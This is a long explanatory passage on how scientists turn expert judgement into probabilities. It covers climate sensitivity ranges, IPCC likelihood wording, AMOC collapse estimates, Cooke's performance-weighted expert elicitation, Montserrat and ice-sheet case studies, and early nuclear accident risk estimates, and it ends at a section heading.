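Much of the narrowing in 2021 followed from a review by 25 researchers, *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020). The review combined studies of individual feedbacks, warming since the 19th century, and past climates. It estimated how much warming would follow a sudden rise in carbon dioxide if the feedbacks of the first 150 years persisted. This measure is close to the traditional definition of sensitivity but more relevant to the next century.

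Studies of the feedbacks alone cannot settle the upper end of the range. Forster and colleagues added up the separate processes and got a net feedback of 1.16 watts per square metre per degree, with a 90% range of 0.51 to 1.81. Dividing 3.93 by these figures gives a central estimate of 3.4°C and a range of 2.2 to 7.7°C.

The warming so far gives a second estimate. Forster and colleagues estimate that by 2019 human activity had added about 2.72 watts per square metre of forcing since 1750 and warmed the planet by about 1.29°C. About 0.79 watts were still accumulating, mostly in the oceans, so the remaining 1.93 were escaping to space. Dividing 1.93 by the warming gives 1.5 watts per degree, which implies a sensitivity of 2.6°C. But the forcing could have been as low as 1.96 or as high as 3.48, largely because nobody knows exactly how much heating the particles in air pollution have offset.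 The same calculation gives a sensitivity of 4.3°C for the lowest forcing and 1.9°C for the highest.

This calculation probably gives too low an answer. Forster and colleagues expect clouds to amplify warming more strongly as the geographical pattern of warming changes. They concluded that the instrumental record is good evidence against very low sensitivities but can't rule out high ones on its own.

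The last ice age provides evidence against very high sensitivities. Suppose, in round numbers, that large ice sheets and low carbon dioxide reduced the forcing by 8 watts per square metre and the world was 5°C colder. That is 1.6 watts per square metre for each degree, which implies a sensitivity of about 2.5°C. If the world was 6°C colder, the sensitivity is about 2.9°C. A sensitivity far above 4.5°C would have made the ice age much colder than geologists think it was. Sherwood and colleagues considered this the strongest evidence against such high values.

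They combined the evidence with Bayes' rule. The analyst gives each possible sensitivity a starting probability and multiplies it by how probable each piece of evidence would be if that sensitivity were correct. The analyst then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

As an invented example, suppose climate sensitivity is 2, 3 or 5°C, with equal initial probability. A line of evidence that is twice as probable under 3°C as under either other value raises the probability of 3°C to 50% and lowers that of 5°C to 25%. Three independent lines of that strength raise the probability of 3°C to 80% and lower that of 5°C to 10%. But if the second and third lines only repeat the first, the correct probability for 5°C is still 25%. An analyst who treated them as independent would understate the chance of the most dangerous value by more than half. Reactor analysts make the same mistake when they overlook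 common-cause failures.

Sherwood and colleagues judged their three lines of evidence largely independent, but they used climate models to help interpret all of them, so one error in the models could affect every line. They therefore tested how the result changed under different assumptions, including dismissing one line entirely. Cooke and Wielicki (2018), in *Probabilistic reasoning about measurements of equilibrium climate sensitivity*, also warn that simple rules for combining such evidence can easily mislead.

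The main calculation gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C, which stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C in the tests. Sherwood and colleagues advised more caution about the 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7°C, which the tests widened to between 2.0 and 5.7°C, mostly at the upper end. The IPCC's 2021 ranges are close to these figures, although its assessors set them by judgement rather than adopting a single calculation.

The IPCC also chose not to give every climate model equal weight. The newest models had a higher average sensitivity than the previous generation. Forster and colleagues found that some of the most and least sensitive models fitted recent warming and past climates less well. They kept the most sensitive models to illustrate outcomes they considered improbable but could not exclude.

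### Claims of higher and lower sensitivity

James Hansen, whose early simulations gave Charney's group its upper bound, thinks the IPCC's estimate is too low. In *Global warming in the pipeline* (2023), he and his colleagues argued for a sensitivity of about 4.8°C, mainly because they thought the ice age was colder than earlier studies had assumed. They argued for about 4.5°C in *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (2025), after global temperature had jumped over the previous two years.

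Hansen's group argued in 2025 that pollution particles have hidden more warming than scientists thought. If so, the total forcing has been smaller than estimated, and the climate must be more sensitive to have warmed as much as it has. In 2020, international rules sharply cut the sulphur in ships' fuel, and the group estimated that the cleaner air added about 0.5 watts per square metre of forcing. Most other published estimates are nearer 0.1. If they are right, the cleaner fuel accounts for little of the jump in temperature and gives little support to a high sensitivity. A couple of hot years can also reflect natural variation, such as the El Niño that began in 2023.

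The ice-age argument has some support. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* uses evidence that the ice age was about 6°C colder than the preindustrial climate, whereas Sherwood and colleagues used 5°C. That change alone would raise the sensitivity estimate. But the paper also accounts for the pattern of ice-age cooling, which differed from the pattern of modern warming and made the climate respond more strongly then. This adjustment lowers the estimate for today's climate.

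A study of clouds also supports a slightly lower estimate of warming. Ice clouds usually reflect less sunlight than clouds of liquid droplets, so when warming turns ice into liquid, clouds reflect more and hold back some of the warming. Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, found that climate models have less cloud ice than satellites observe. This effect was also weaker in models with less ice, so the team used the satellite data to correct the models' average.

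The correction raised the damping effect from 0.18 to 0.43 watts per square metre per degree. On its own, that change would lower a sensitivity of 3.2°C to about 2.7°C. When Zhou and colleagues combined it with the other evidence in Sherwood's framework, the central estimate fell only from 3.2 to 3.0°C, and the 66% range became 2.5 to 3.7°C. The relationship comes from just eight models. It held up when the researchers left out each model in turn, but that test can't detect an error that all eight share.

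Other recent work counts against low values. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that models with low sensitivity failed to reproduce the rapid growth since 2001 in the heat the Earth is accumulating. Together, these studies leave 3°C as a reasonable central estimate. Hansen's estimate of 4.5°C is outside the IPCC's 66% range but inside its 90% range.

### What "likely" and "confidence" mean

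The IPCC assigns fixed probability ranges to ordinary words. "Virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. The IPCC's 90% range for climate sensitivity is 2°C to 5°C, with up to about a 5% chance that the value is above 5°C and the same chance that it is below 2°C.

The IPCC rates confidence on a separate scale, from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence supports a finding and how far that evidence agrees. In its final wording on climate sensitivity, it gave high confidence to the lower limit of 2°C but only medium confidence to the upper limit of 5°C. Two limits with the same stated probability can therefore have different amounts of evidence behind them.

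David Budescu and colleagues (2009) gave volunteers sentences from an IPCC report. The volunteers read the probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could consult its definitions. Printing the numbers beside the words helped. These results support Hickman's complaint about words such as "negligible" and suggest that a glossary only partly fixes the problem.

### Why emissions scenarios have no probabilities

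How warm the world will be in 2100 depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit as well as on climate sensitivity. Charney's group said it was not competent to predict the future of human society, and the IPCC still treats emissions and climate sensitivity as separate questions. In 2021 it estimated that warming by the last two decades of this century would very likely be 1.0 to 1.8°C with very low emissions and 3.3 to 5.7°C with very high ones. It did not attach a probability to either scenario, so it gave no overall probability of exceeding, say, 4°C.

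The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected to this practice in *Nature* in 2001, arguing that if experts would not say how probable each scenario was, policymakers would guess for themselves with less knowledge. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had helped develop the IPCC's scenarios, replied that emissions depend on choices people have yet to make. They thought probabilities borrowed from natural science would give a false impression of knowledge about society.

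The IPCC gives a separate range of warming for each emissions scenario, which is mainly what a government needs when deciding whether to cut emissions. A city deciding how high to build a sea wall has almost no influence on global emissions, so it needs some idea of which scenarios are more probable. Without probabilities from the IPCC, the city has to estimate them itself. The IPCC's 2021 report partly addressed this by describing the likelihood of the highest-emission scenarios as low, given changes in the energy industry.

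In *Less than 2 °C warming by 2100 unlikely*, Adrian Raftery and colleagues (2017) estimated full probabilities for warming by projecting population, income and the carbon emitted per dollar of output from past trends. They got a 90% range of 2.0 to 4.9°C by 2100 and a 5% chance of staying below 2°C. Their forecast treats future policy as a continuation of past policy, an assumption that Grübler and Nakićenović distrusted.

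### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

Climate scientists are also cautious about abrupt changes. In 2021, the IPCC said it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions, but it gave no probability for that outcome. Its evidence for the possible rise included a panel's judgements about ice sheets.

The best-known dispute concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. It helps keep northwestern Europe mild. Melting ice and heavier rain could dilute the salt in the northern water, making it too light to sink, and the circulation might then collapse.

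In 2013 the IPCC considered a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation this century "very unlikely", which means a chance of 10% or less. In 2021 it expressed only "medium confidence" that no abrupt collapse would happen before 2100. The new wording conveys more doubt but gives no probability, so readers cannot tell whether the estimated chance of a collapse is now 10% or 30%.

In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated that the circulation would probably collapse around the middle of this century if conditions kept changing at the same rate, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances and fluctuate more as they approach a tipping point. The Ditlevsens looked for this pattern in sea-surface temperatures since 1870, which they used as a stand-in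 for the circulation because direct measurements cover only about two decades.

Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to other temperature records and other ways of representing the circulation, and their estimated collapse dates ranged from 2050 to 8065. The Ditlevsens' range covered the statistical uncertainty within one model and one main set of data, but left out most of the doubt about whether that model and data were the right ones. Ben-Yami's result shows that the historical data can't fix a date, though it doesn't make an early collapse improbable.

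Climate models' projections differ less for the coming decades than for later centuries. Jonathan Baker and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models under extreme warming or large additions of fresh water. The Atlantic overturning circulation weakened but did not stop, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) followed a smaller set of models beyond 2100 and found that the northern part of the circulation shut down in about 70% of runs with high emissions and 25% with low emissions. The two results depend partly on the definition of collapse, since Baker's team did not count the circulation as collapsed if a weak flow remained.

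The 70% is a share of simulations, not the probability of a shutdown. The models with extended simulations were not a random sample of all possible models, and many models share code and assumptions. An analyst could start from the 70% but would still have to judge how often such models are wrong in the same direction.

### Whether the tail should decide policy

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the most extreme outcomes could matter more than the central estimate. Roe and Baker's formula shows how this can happen. At very high levels of warming, the chance of exceeding a given level falls by about half each time that level doubles. If damage grows with the square of warming, it quadruples with each doubling, so rarer outcomes add more to the expected damage than more common ones, and the expected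 damage has no limit.

Weitzman reached a similar result from more general assumptions about how little people can learn from limited data and how much they would fear losing nearly everything they consume. Taken literally, his "dismal theorem" means that a society should give up almost all its present income to avoid even a tiny chance of ruin. He concluded that the result of an ordinary cost-benefit analysis can depend mostly on where the analyst cuts off the tail of the probability distribution, not that society should make that sacrifice.

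William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and the harm from losing the last of one's income has no upper limit. He pointed out that societies don't act as if that harm were unlimited, since they accept small risks of catastrophe from asteroids and other causes without spending everything to prevent them.

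Gerard Roe, who had helped derive the long tail, added a physical objection with Yoram Bauman in *Climate sensitivity: should the climate tail wag the policy dog?* (2013). The oceans delay warming, and the delay grows steeply with the sensitivity. A world with a sensitivity of 10°C would take many centuries to warm by that much, so people would have time to learn that the sensitivity was high and respond. This weakens the case for basing policy entirely on the far tail. The delay is less reassuring for a sensitivity of 5 or 6°C, which could cause severe harm much sooner.

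In 2010, the United States government put a price on the damage from carbon dioxide. It used Roe and Baker's curve, but adjusted it to match the IPCC's 2007 range and cut it off at 10°C. The central estimate was $21 for each tonne emitted that year. Officials also published a figure of $65, the 95th percentile of the same calculation, to represent unusually bad outcomes. Agencies then used these prices to judge regulations such as efficiency standards for appliances.

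## How are experts' judgements turned into probabilities?

Every method described so far depends on experts where data are lacking. Specialists estimated how reactor containments would respond to a meltdown, and ten earth scientists, all weighted equally, supplied the probabilities for magma at Yucca Mountain. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing experts on questions with known answers and giving more weight to those who do well. He called this the classical model because it treats each expert as a hypothesis to test, as in classical statistics. It is the best-known method of structured expert elicitation that scores experts on their performance.

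### Testing the experts

Each expert answers target questions, which the client cares about, and calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question, the expert gives three values for an uncertain quantity. The expert should think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. The first and third values bound a 90% range.

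*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a question put to a panel of 48 experts on foodborne illness. American inspectors had tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for salmonella in 2016, and the experts had to estimate how many were positive. The answer was 200. Nobody expected them to know the figure, but a good expert's 90% ranges should contain the true value about nine times in ten.

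The best calibration questions are predictions about the same subject as the target questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, imagine a panel that must estimate the childhood vaccination rate in 2030. In November, the panel is asked to predict the rates that an official report will publish in December. Such questions are often impossible to find. For a parasite newly discovered in one species of oyster, analysts had to make another choice of reference class, this time among questions, and asked about the same parasite in a different oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster.

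### Scoring and weighting

The three values divide the possible answers to each question into four intervals. Over many questions, the true answer should fall into these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The table shows two invented experts who have each answered ten questions.

| Where the truth fell | Expected in ten questions | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
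| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |

To measure how far an expert's actual shares, s, depart from the expected shares, p, the analyst calculates

I(s, p) = sum of s × ln(s ÷ p) over the four intervals

For Expert A, the four terms are 0.069, −0.047, 0.053 and 0, and their total is 0.075. For Expert B, the total is 0.751. The analyst multiplies each total by 2N, where N is the number of questions, and gets 1.5 for A and 15.0 for B.

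If an expert is perfectly calibrated and N is large, 2N·I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how large such mismatches become by chance. The expert's statistical accuracy is the p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is 0.68 for A and 0.002 for B, whose 90% ranges missed the truth six times in ten.

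With ten questions, nobody can match the expected shares exactly, so the highest possible score is 0.83. An expert whose ranges always contain the true answer, with half the answers above the expert's middle values and half below, scores only 0.55, because a 90% range should sometimes miss. That is still a respectable score, and anyone could get it by giving extremely wide ranges, so the analyst also scores how informative the answers are.

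The information score compares the expert's distribution with one that spreads probability evenly across all plausible values. By default, those run from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave (or the true value, if it lies outside them), extended by 10% of that range at each end. For each of the four intervals, the analyst divides the probability the expert assigned to it by the interval's share of the whole span, takes the natural logarithm and multiplies by the same probability. The analyst then adds the four results and averages the totals over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

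An expert's weight is proportional to their accuracy score multiplied by their information score. Suppose expert A has an information score of 0.55 and expert B, whose ranges are half as wide, has a score of 1.14. Multiplying by their accuracy scores gives 0.37 for A and 0.002 for B, so B gets about half a percent of the total weight. Accuracy scores often differ between experts by a factor of thousands, and information scores by a factor of only a few, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

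Experts whose accuracy scores fall below a cut-off get zero weight. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries each expert's accuracy score in turn, works out the panel's combined answers to the calibration questions, and scores those answers as if they came from another expert. The analyst then uses the cut-off that gave the best score. In a common variation, the weights also change from question to question, so an expert counts for less on a question where they gave a wide range.

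Finally, the analyst uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their three values directly is easier, but the result can be badly wrong. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities gives a range from about 0 to 11, which preserves the disagreement. In the beef example, the average of the experts' middle values was 533, while the middle values of the combined distributions were close to the true value of 200.

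### Whether the weights help

Most experts do badly on these tests. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in Cooke and colleagues' collection had accuracy scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. Combined answers do much better. In 74 studies that Hanea and Nane examined, only about 7% of the combinations, which included equally weighted ones, fell below the threshold. A panel can therefore be well calibrated even when most of its members are not, and the case for Cooke's method depends on whether unequal weights improve on equal ones.

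Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. The panels had between 4 and 21 experts and between 7 and 17 calibration questions. Performance weights had a higher combined score (accuracy multiplied by information) in every study but one, a panel of four experts on child health insurance in Nebraska. But this is weak evidence, because the analysts had chosen the weights to do well on the same questions.

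A fairer test scores the weights on questions that weren't used to calculate them. Colson and Cooke calculated the weights from 80% of each panel's calibration questions and scored the results on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the two methods were equally good. On average, their combined score was 1.4 times that of equal weights, much less than the 3.4 times found when the same questions were used for both weighting and scoring.

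The update by Cooke and colleagues covered 49 studies and 580 calibration questions. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists all the subjects, which range from eruptions of Vesuvius to sheep scab and food prices after Brexit. On the questions set aside, performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Their average accuracy score was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights, but they won because they were more informative. Doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% range.

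Whether this is an improvement depends on the use. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so neither method's accuracy score is alarming, and a client choosing between two vaccines may accept slightly lower accuracy in return for a much narrower range. Someone planning for a catastrophe cares most about the extreme end of the range, and that is where too narrow a range does the most damage. For that purpose, multiplying the accuracy score by the narrowness score could favour the wrong method.

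Cooke and colleagues also looked at the accuracy of single best guesses. The typical error from averaging the experts' middle values was 1.65 times the error from combining their whole distributions with performance weights, and 1.46 times the error from combining them with equal weights. Performance weights therefore made the error only about 12% smaller than equal weights did. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining the whole distributions, which any analyst can do without calibration questions.

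### Objections to the weights

The decision analyst Robert Clemen first questioned whether performance weights would do well on questions that weren't used to set them. In 2008 he took 14 studies, removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of the 14 studies, which could easily be luck.

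Cooke replied that this test is biased against his method. For example, two experts might put the chance of heads at 80% and 20% for a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. Weighting the experts by how well their forecasts fit the tosses gives them equal weight and a combined forecast of 50%. If one tail is removed, the remaining tosses favour the first expert, who gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%. That leaves only a 32% chance for the removed tail. Removing a head instead has the opposite effect, so the method predicts the removed toss poorly in both cases.

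The bias is real, but the example also shows how much the weights can depend on one question. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that removing a single question can change an expert's accuracy score by a factor of three or more. Their own test, which holds out several questions at once, is better than Clemen's, but it leaves only two questions for scoring when a panel has ten calibration questions. Cooke is an author of both large evaluations. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng, who removed one question at a time as Clemen did, found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 earlier studies but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke report discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's figures and those from the standard software.

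Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe objected more broadly in *Risk Analysis* in 2015. They doubted that weighting experts unequally would bring much benefit, because a reliable and valid measure of expertise is so hard to build. An expert's good score on calibration questions might reflect luck, or a talent for answering such questions that has little to do with judging the target question.

Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck by shuffling their answers. For each calibration question, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers among its members, which produced artificial experts with no lasting skill. They did this 1,000 times for each study. If the real differences were luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. Chance would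 produce only two or three such studies.

This is good evidence that experts differ consistently across a set of calibration questions, but it can't show that the differences extend to the target questions. Some probably do, since people who habitually give ranges that are too narrow are likely to do so on any question in the same format. Knowledge of the subject may carry over less well, and so may skill at a different kind of task. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which the experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging the connections between quantities.

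Accuracy scores based on small question sets are imprecise, even if Cooke is right about skill. The chi-square approximation fits poorly with only ten questions. Hanea and Nane describe two experts with identical 90% ranges whose accuracy scores are 0.83 and 0.39. The expert whose middle value was exactly right four times gets the lower score, because the scoring rule counts an exact hit as falling in the interval below. Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts should treat accuracy scores as rough indications and should not read much into a difference between two good ones. Yet if two experts are equally informative and both pass the cut-off, the weighting formula gives the one who scores 0.83 about twice the weight of the one who scores 0.39.

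Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 calibration questions, instead of the eight to ten that Cooke first suggested. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Cooke's Classical Model*, De Nooy (2025) removed experts and questions from the same 49 studies and found that the results changed less in studies with more experts.

Clients may also be uneasy about how few experts receive any weight. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, one expert received all of it. Hanea and Nane reply that the other experts still help to set the range of plausible values and let the analyst check whether the result holds when an expert is removed. Even so, an official who paid for a panel of ten may struggle to explain why the published probability is one person's opinion.

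### The Montserrat eruption

The Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat began to erupt in July 1995, after centuries of quiet. Willy Aspinall, a British specialist in volcanic and earthquake risk, introduced Cooke's method to the scientists advising the island's government. The scientists had little data and disagreed with each other, and officials needed to know which areas to evacuate. In June 1997, flows of hot gas and rock killed 19 people inside the evacuated zone.

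The scientists took a calibration test, and Aspinall weighted their judgements by their scores. They estimated the chances of events over the following months, such as a collapse of the lava dome large enough to send hot flows down a certain valley. Analysts then combined these chances with simulations of the flows and population data to estimate how many people might die and the risk to a person in each zone. The government could use the results when it moved the boundaries of the closed areas. Cooke and colleagues describe the method as a key aid to decisions throughout the eruption, which they date from 1995 to 2018.

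Montserrat suited the method well. The volcano was so active that many of the forecasts could be checked within months, and much the same group of experts met repeatedly, so they could learn from their errors. As in the calibration test, they made many judgements and soon saw the answers. Colson and Cooke left Montserrat out of their 33 studies because its panels overlapped too much to count as independent, so their evidence for the weights does not include the method's best-known use.

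### The ice-sheet study

Ice sheets are a harder case because the outcomes won't be known for most of a century. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber, Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues, including Aspinall and Cooke, published a study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on how much melting ice in Greenland and Antarctica would raise sea level. They asked experts because computer models could not yet reliably predict how fast the ice would flow into the ocean.

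| Scenario | Middle estimate of the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 | 95% value |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C of warming | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C of warming | 51 cm | 178 cm |

When the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of mountain glaciers were also included, the 95% value for total sea-level rise in the warmer scenario was more than two metres. The panel thus gave about a 5% chance to a rise that most planners had not considered, and Bamber's team recommended that they start considering it. These estimates were among the evidence behind the IPCC's 2021 statement that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres. By 2200, the 95% value for the ice sheets alone was 7.5 metres.

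The team also asked the experts how the parts of the problem were connected. If Greenland loses ice unusually fast, for instance, West Antarctica may do so too, because both respond to the same warming. Such a connection doesn't change the average total ice loss, but it makes very large totals more likely. As with common-cause failures in a reactor, treating the parts as independent would have made the worst outcomes look less likely than the experts thought they were.

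Cooke and colleagues later used the panel, which had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, to illustrate how unstable the weights can be. They calculated the weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and seven of those eight received none in some versions and all of it in others. They concluded that such tests can support the weighting method in general but not any particular set of weights. A different choice of calibration questions could have based the sea-level estimate on a different expert's answers, and one expert's opinion is likely to matter most for the 95% value.

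### The IDEA protocol

Ecologists often prefer a cheaper procedure, the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert studies the problem and makes a private estimate, discusses the group's estimates with the other experts, and then makes a second private estimate. The analyst usually averages the second estimates with equal weights. Experts first give the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess, and finally how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) say in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* that this order of questions makes people less overconfident than asking for fixed percentages. They added Cooke's weights to an IDEA study of the Great Barrier Reef with 13 questions, and found that the weights could improve the result but were not guaranteed to. The main difference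 between the two methods is whether experts discuss their estimates. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings, but it can also spread one confident person's error to the whole group. Cooke's original procedure avoided this by interviewing each expert alone, although many later studies have used workshops.

### From ordinary quantities to rare catastrophes

All of this evidence concerns ordinary quantities, such as the number of contaminated beef samples. An analyst who relies on it for a rare catastrophe has to assume that people who judge ordinary quantities well also judge tiny probabilities well.

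Analysts can't check that assumption directly with the classical model, because the most extreme values it uses are the 5% and 95% points. An expert could place both perfectly and still be very wrong about what has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. If analysts asked for 99.9% values instead, they would need about 3,000 questions to show, with 95% confidence, that the truth exceeds those values no more than once in 1,000 times. That figure comes from the rule of three and assumes the truth never exceeds the expert's value in any of the questions. The 49 studies in Cooke and colleagues' collection contain 580 questions in total.

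Forecasting tournaments face a similar problem, although forecasters usually give the probability of an event instead of a range for a quantity. Philip Tetlock's team picked its superforecasters by their scores, which Colson and Cooke compare to giving zero weight to 98% of participants. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor use a calculation to argue that ordinary scoring would miss a tendency to overestimate very small risks.

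Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always knows and reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Each forecasts a separate set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each must make before F has a 95% chance of getting the better score. They put the answer at about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Under the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, they put it at about a trillion. The example as described gives a figure nearer two billion for the logarithmic score, which strengthens their argument.

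The numbers are so large because F and G differ on only one event in 100, and only slightly on that one, so luck on the other 99 obscures the difference. The result therefore depends on how the test is set up. If F and G forecast the same events, their luck on the ordinary ones cancels out, and about 110,000 forecasts are enough under the logarithmic score. If all the events also have true probabilities below 1%, roughly 1,100 are enough.

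An even simpler test would catch the error that worries Narayanan and Kapoor most, which is giving a 1% chance to events that are really one in a million. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events expects about three to happen. If each chance is really one in a million, almost certainly none will, and by the rule of three that is enough to reject 1% as the average rate. So their claim that the error is "empirically undetectable" is too strong, though it holds for records made up mostly of everyday questions, which is the kind most forecasters have.

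Tournament organizers could include several hundred unlikely events that will be settled within a year to learn who habitually gives 1% to things that almost never happen. They could not test much smaller probabilities, because showing that a set of events has an average chance below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent cases in which the event never occurred. Such tests would also measure only a forecaster's general habits, not their knowledge of a particular catastrophe.

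The logarithmic score severely penalizes the opposite error. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, which no later success can repair. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that a forecaster with only a vague idea of a small risk should rationally report the high end of their range. Forecasters can also have a reason to report a high number that doesn't depend on protecting their score. A forecaster torn equally between 1% and one in a million should report the average, about 0.5%, for the same reason that an unlikely branch can dominate the mean of a seismologist's logic tree. This average correctly summarizes what the forecaster believes, even though it looks like exaggeration to anyone who thinks one in a million is the right answer.

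Researchers have tried rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, which avoids the long wait to see who was right. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this worked as well as ordinary scoring for questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. The method does not solve the problem for rare catastrophes, because forecasters who share a mistaken belief can still predict one another accurately.

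The better-supported approach is to ask experts about parts of the catastrophe that resemble things people have measured. In the 1990s the European Union and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored elicitations on the consequences of reactor accidents. One panel estimated how radioactive material would spread through the air. Analysts could test this panel with 23 calibration questions because scientists had released harmless tracers into the wind and measured where they went. They could not have tested it on the death toll from a meltdown. To estimate that toll, analysts still had to model how the spread of material connected to the rest of the accident, and the calibration questions could not show whether their model was missing a step.

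## When did these fields start giving numbers, and where do analysts still refuse?

Nuclear engineers now publish more accident probabilities than almost anyone else, but for about 25 years many of them doubted that anybody could calculate them. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons reactors, set up a safeguards committee under the physicist Edward Teller. The committee could not tell how often a reactor might explode, so it relied on distance. It wanted nobody to live within R miles of a reactor, where R was 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts.

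For a 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford in Washington state, which made plutonium for bombs, the rule gave five miles. A map in Bartel's history, *WASH-1400*, shows the circles around Hanford's reactors extending beyond the government's land. A modern power reactor producing about 3,000 megawatts of heat would need 17 miles.

The committee would have welcomed a probability. According to Wellock, it observed in 1950 that experts in other technologies routinely assessed risk this way, and that a one in a million chance of disaster would end its concern. In 1953 the statistics director at General Electric, which operated Hanford, proposed a method. He reasoned that a disaster would come at the end of a series of small malfunctions and mistakes, so analysts could study each one separately and combine the results.

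General Electric gave up on this idea within eight months, although Rasmussen's study was based on it two decades later. The company's staff could not think of every path to a failure, and they had not recorded their failure data in a form the calculation could use. The statisticians and reactor engineers also didn't understand each other's fields. In 1964 the staff still reported that they had no working model.

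### WASH-740 and the experts who would not answer

In 1957 Congress was about to limit the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, so it wanted to know how much damage one could do. The AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as WASH-740, estimated that in the worst case, an accident at a fairly small power reactor would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of damage. Time magazine later judged that this example had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any critic's argument.

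The commission's public estimate of one in a million per reactor per year came from the experts who agreed to answer its poll. Others refused because they thought the probability was unknowable and that giving any number would support the idea that someone could calculate it.

The later history partly bears them out. Wellock writes that the figure of one in a million strongly influenced regulators until 1974, when Rasmussen's draft put the chance of a meltdown at one in 17,000. But the published study put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people at one in 100 million, well below the 1957 figure. The old guess had no method behind it, so people could apply it to either kind of accident. It was far too low for meltdowns and, if Rasmussen was right, too high for the catastrophe it originally described.

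In 1964 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for an update to the Brookhaven Report. Frank Pittman, the Atomic Energy Commission's head of reactor research, had warned that applying the same methods to larger reactors might give worse results. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* confirms that the results were worse and gives the new worst case as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage.

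The AEC hoped that a low probability would make these figures less frightening, but neither of the two estimates it obtained helped. One set a limit of one major accident per 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a country with 1,000 reactors. The other went as low as 10⁻¹⁶ per year, or one major accident per reactor in about 700,000 times the age of the universe. (Bartel's history prints this figure as 10⁻⁶ in one sentence, but the comparison works only for 10⁻¹⁶.) The commission attributed the error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents and did not publish any of the update.

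### How the AEC came to want a number

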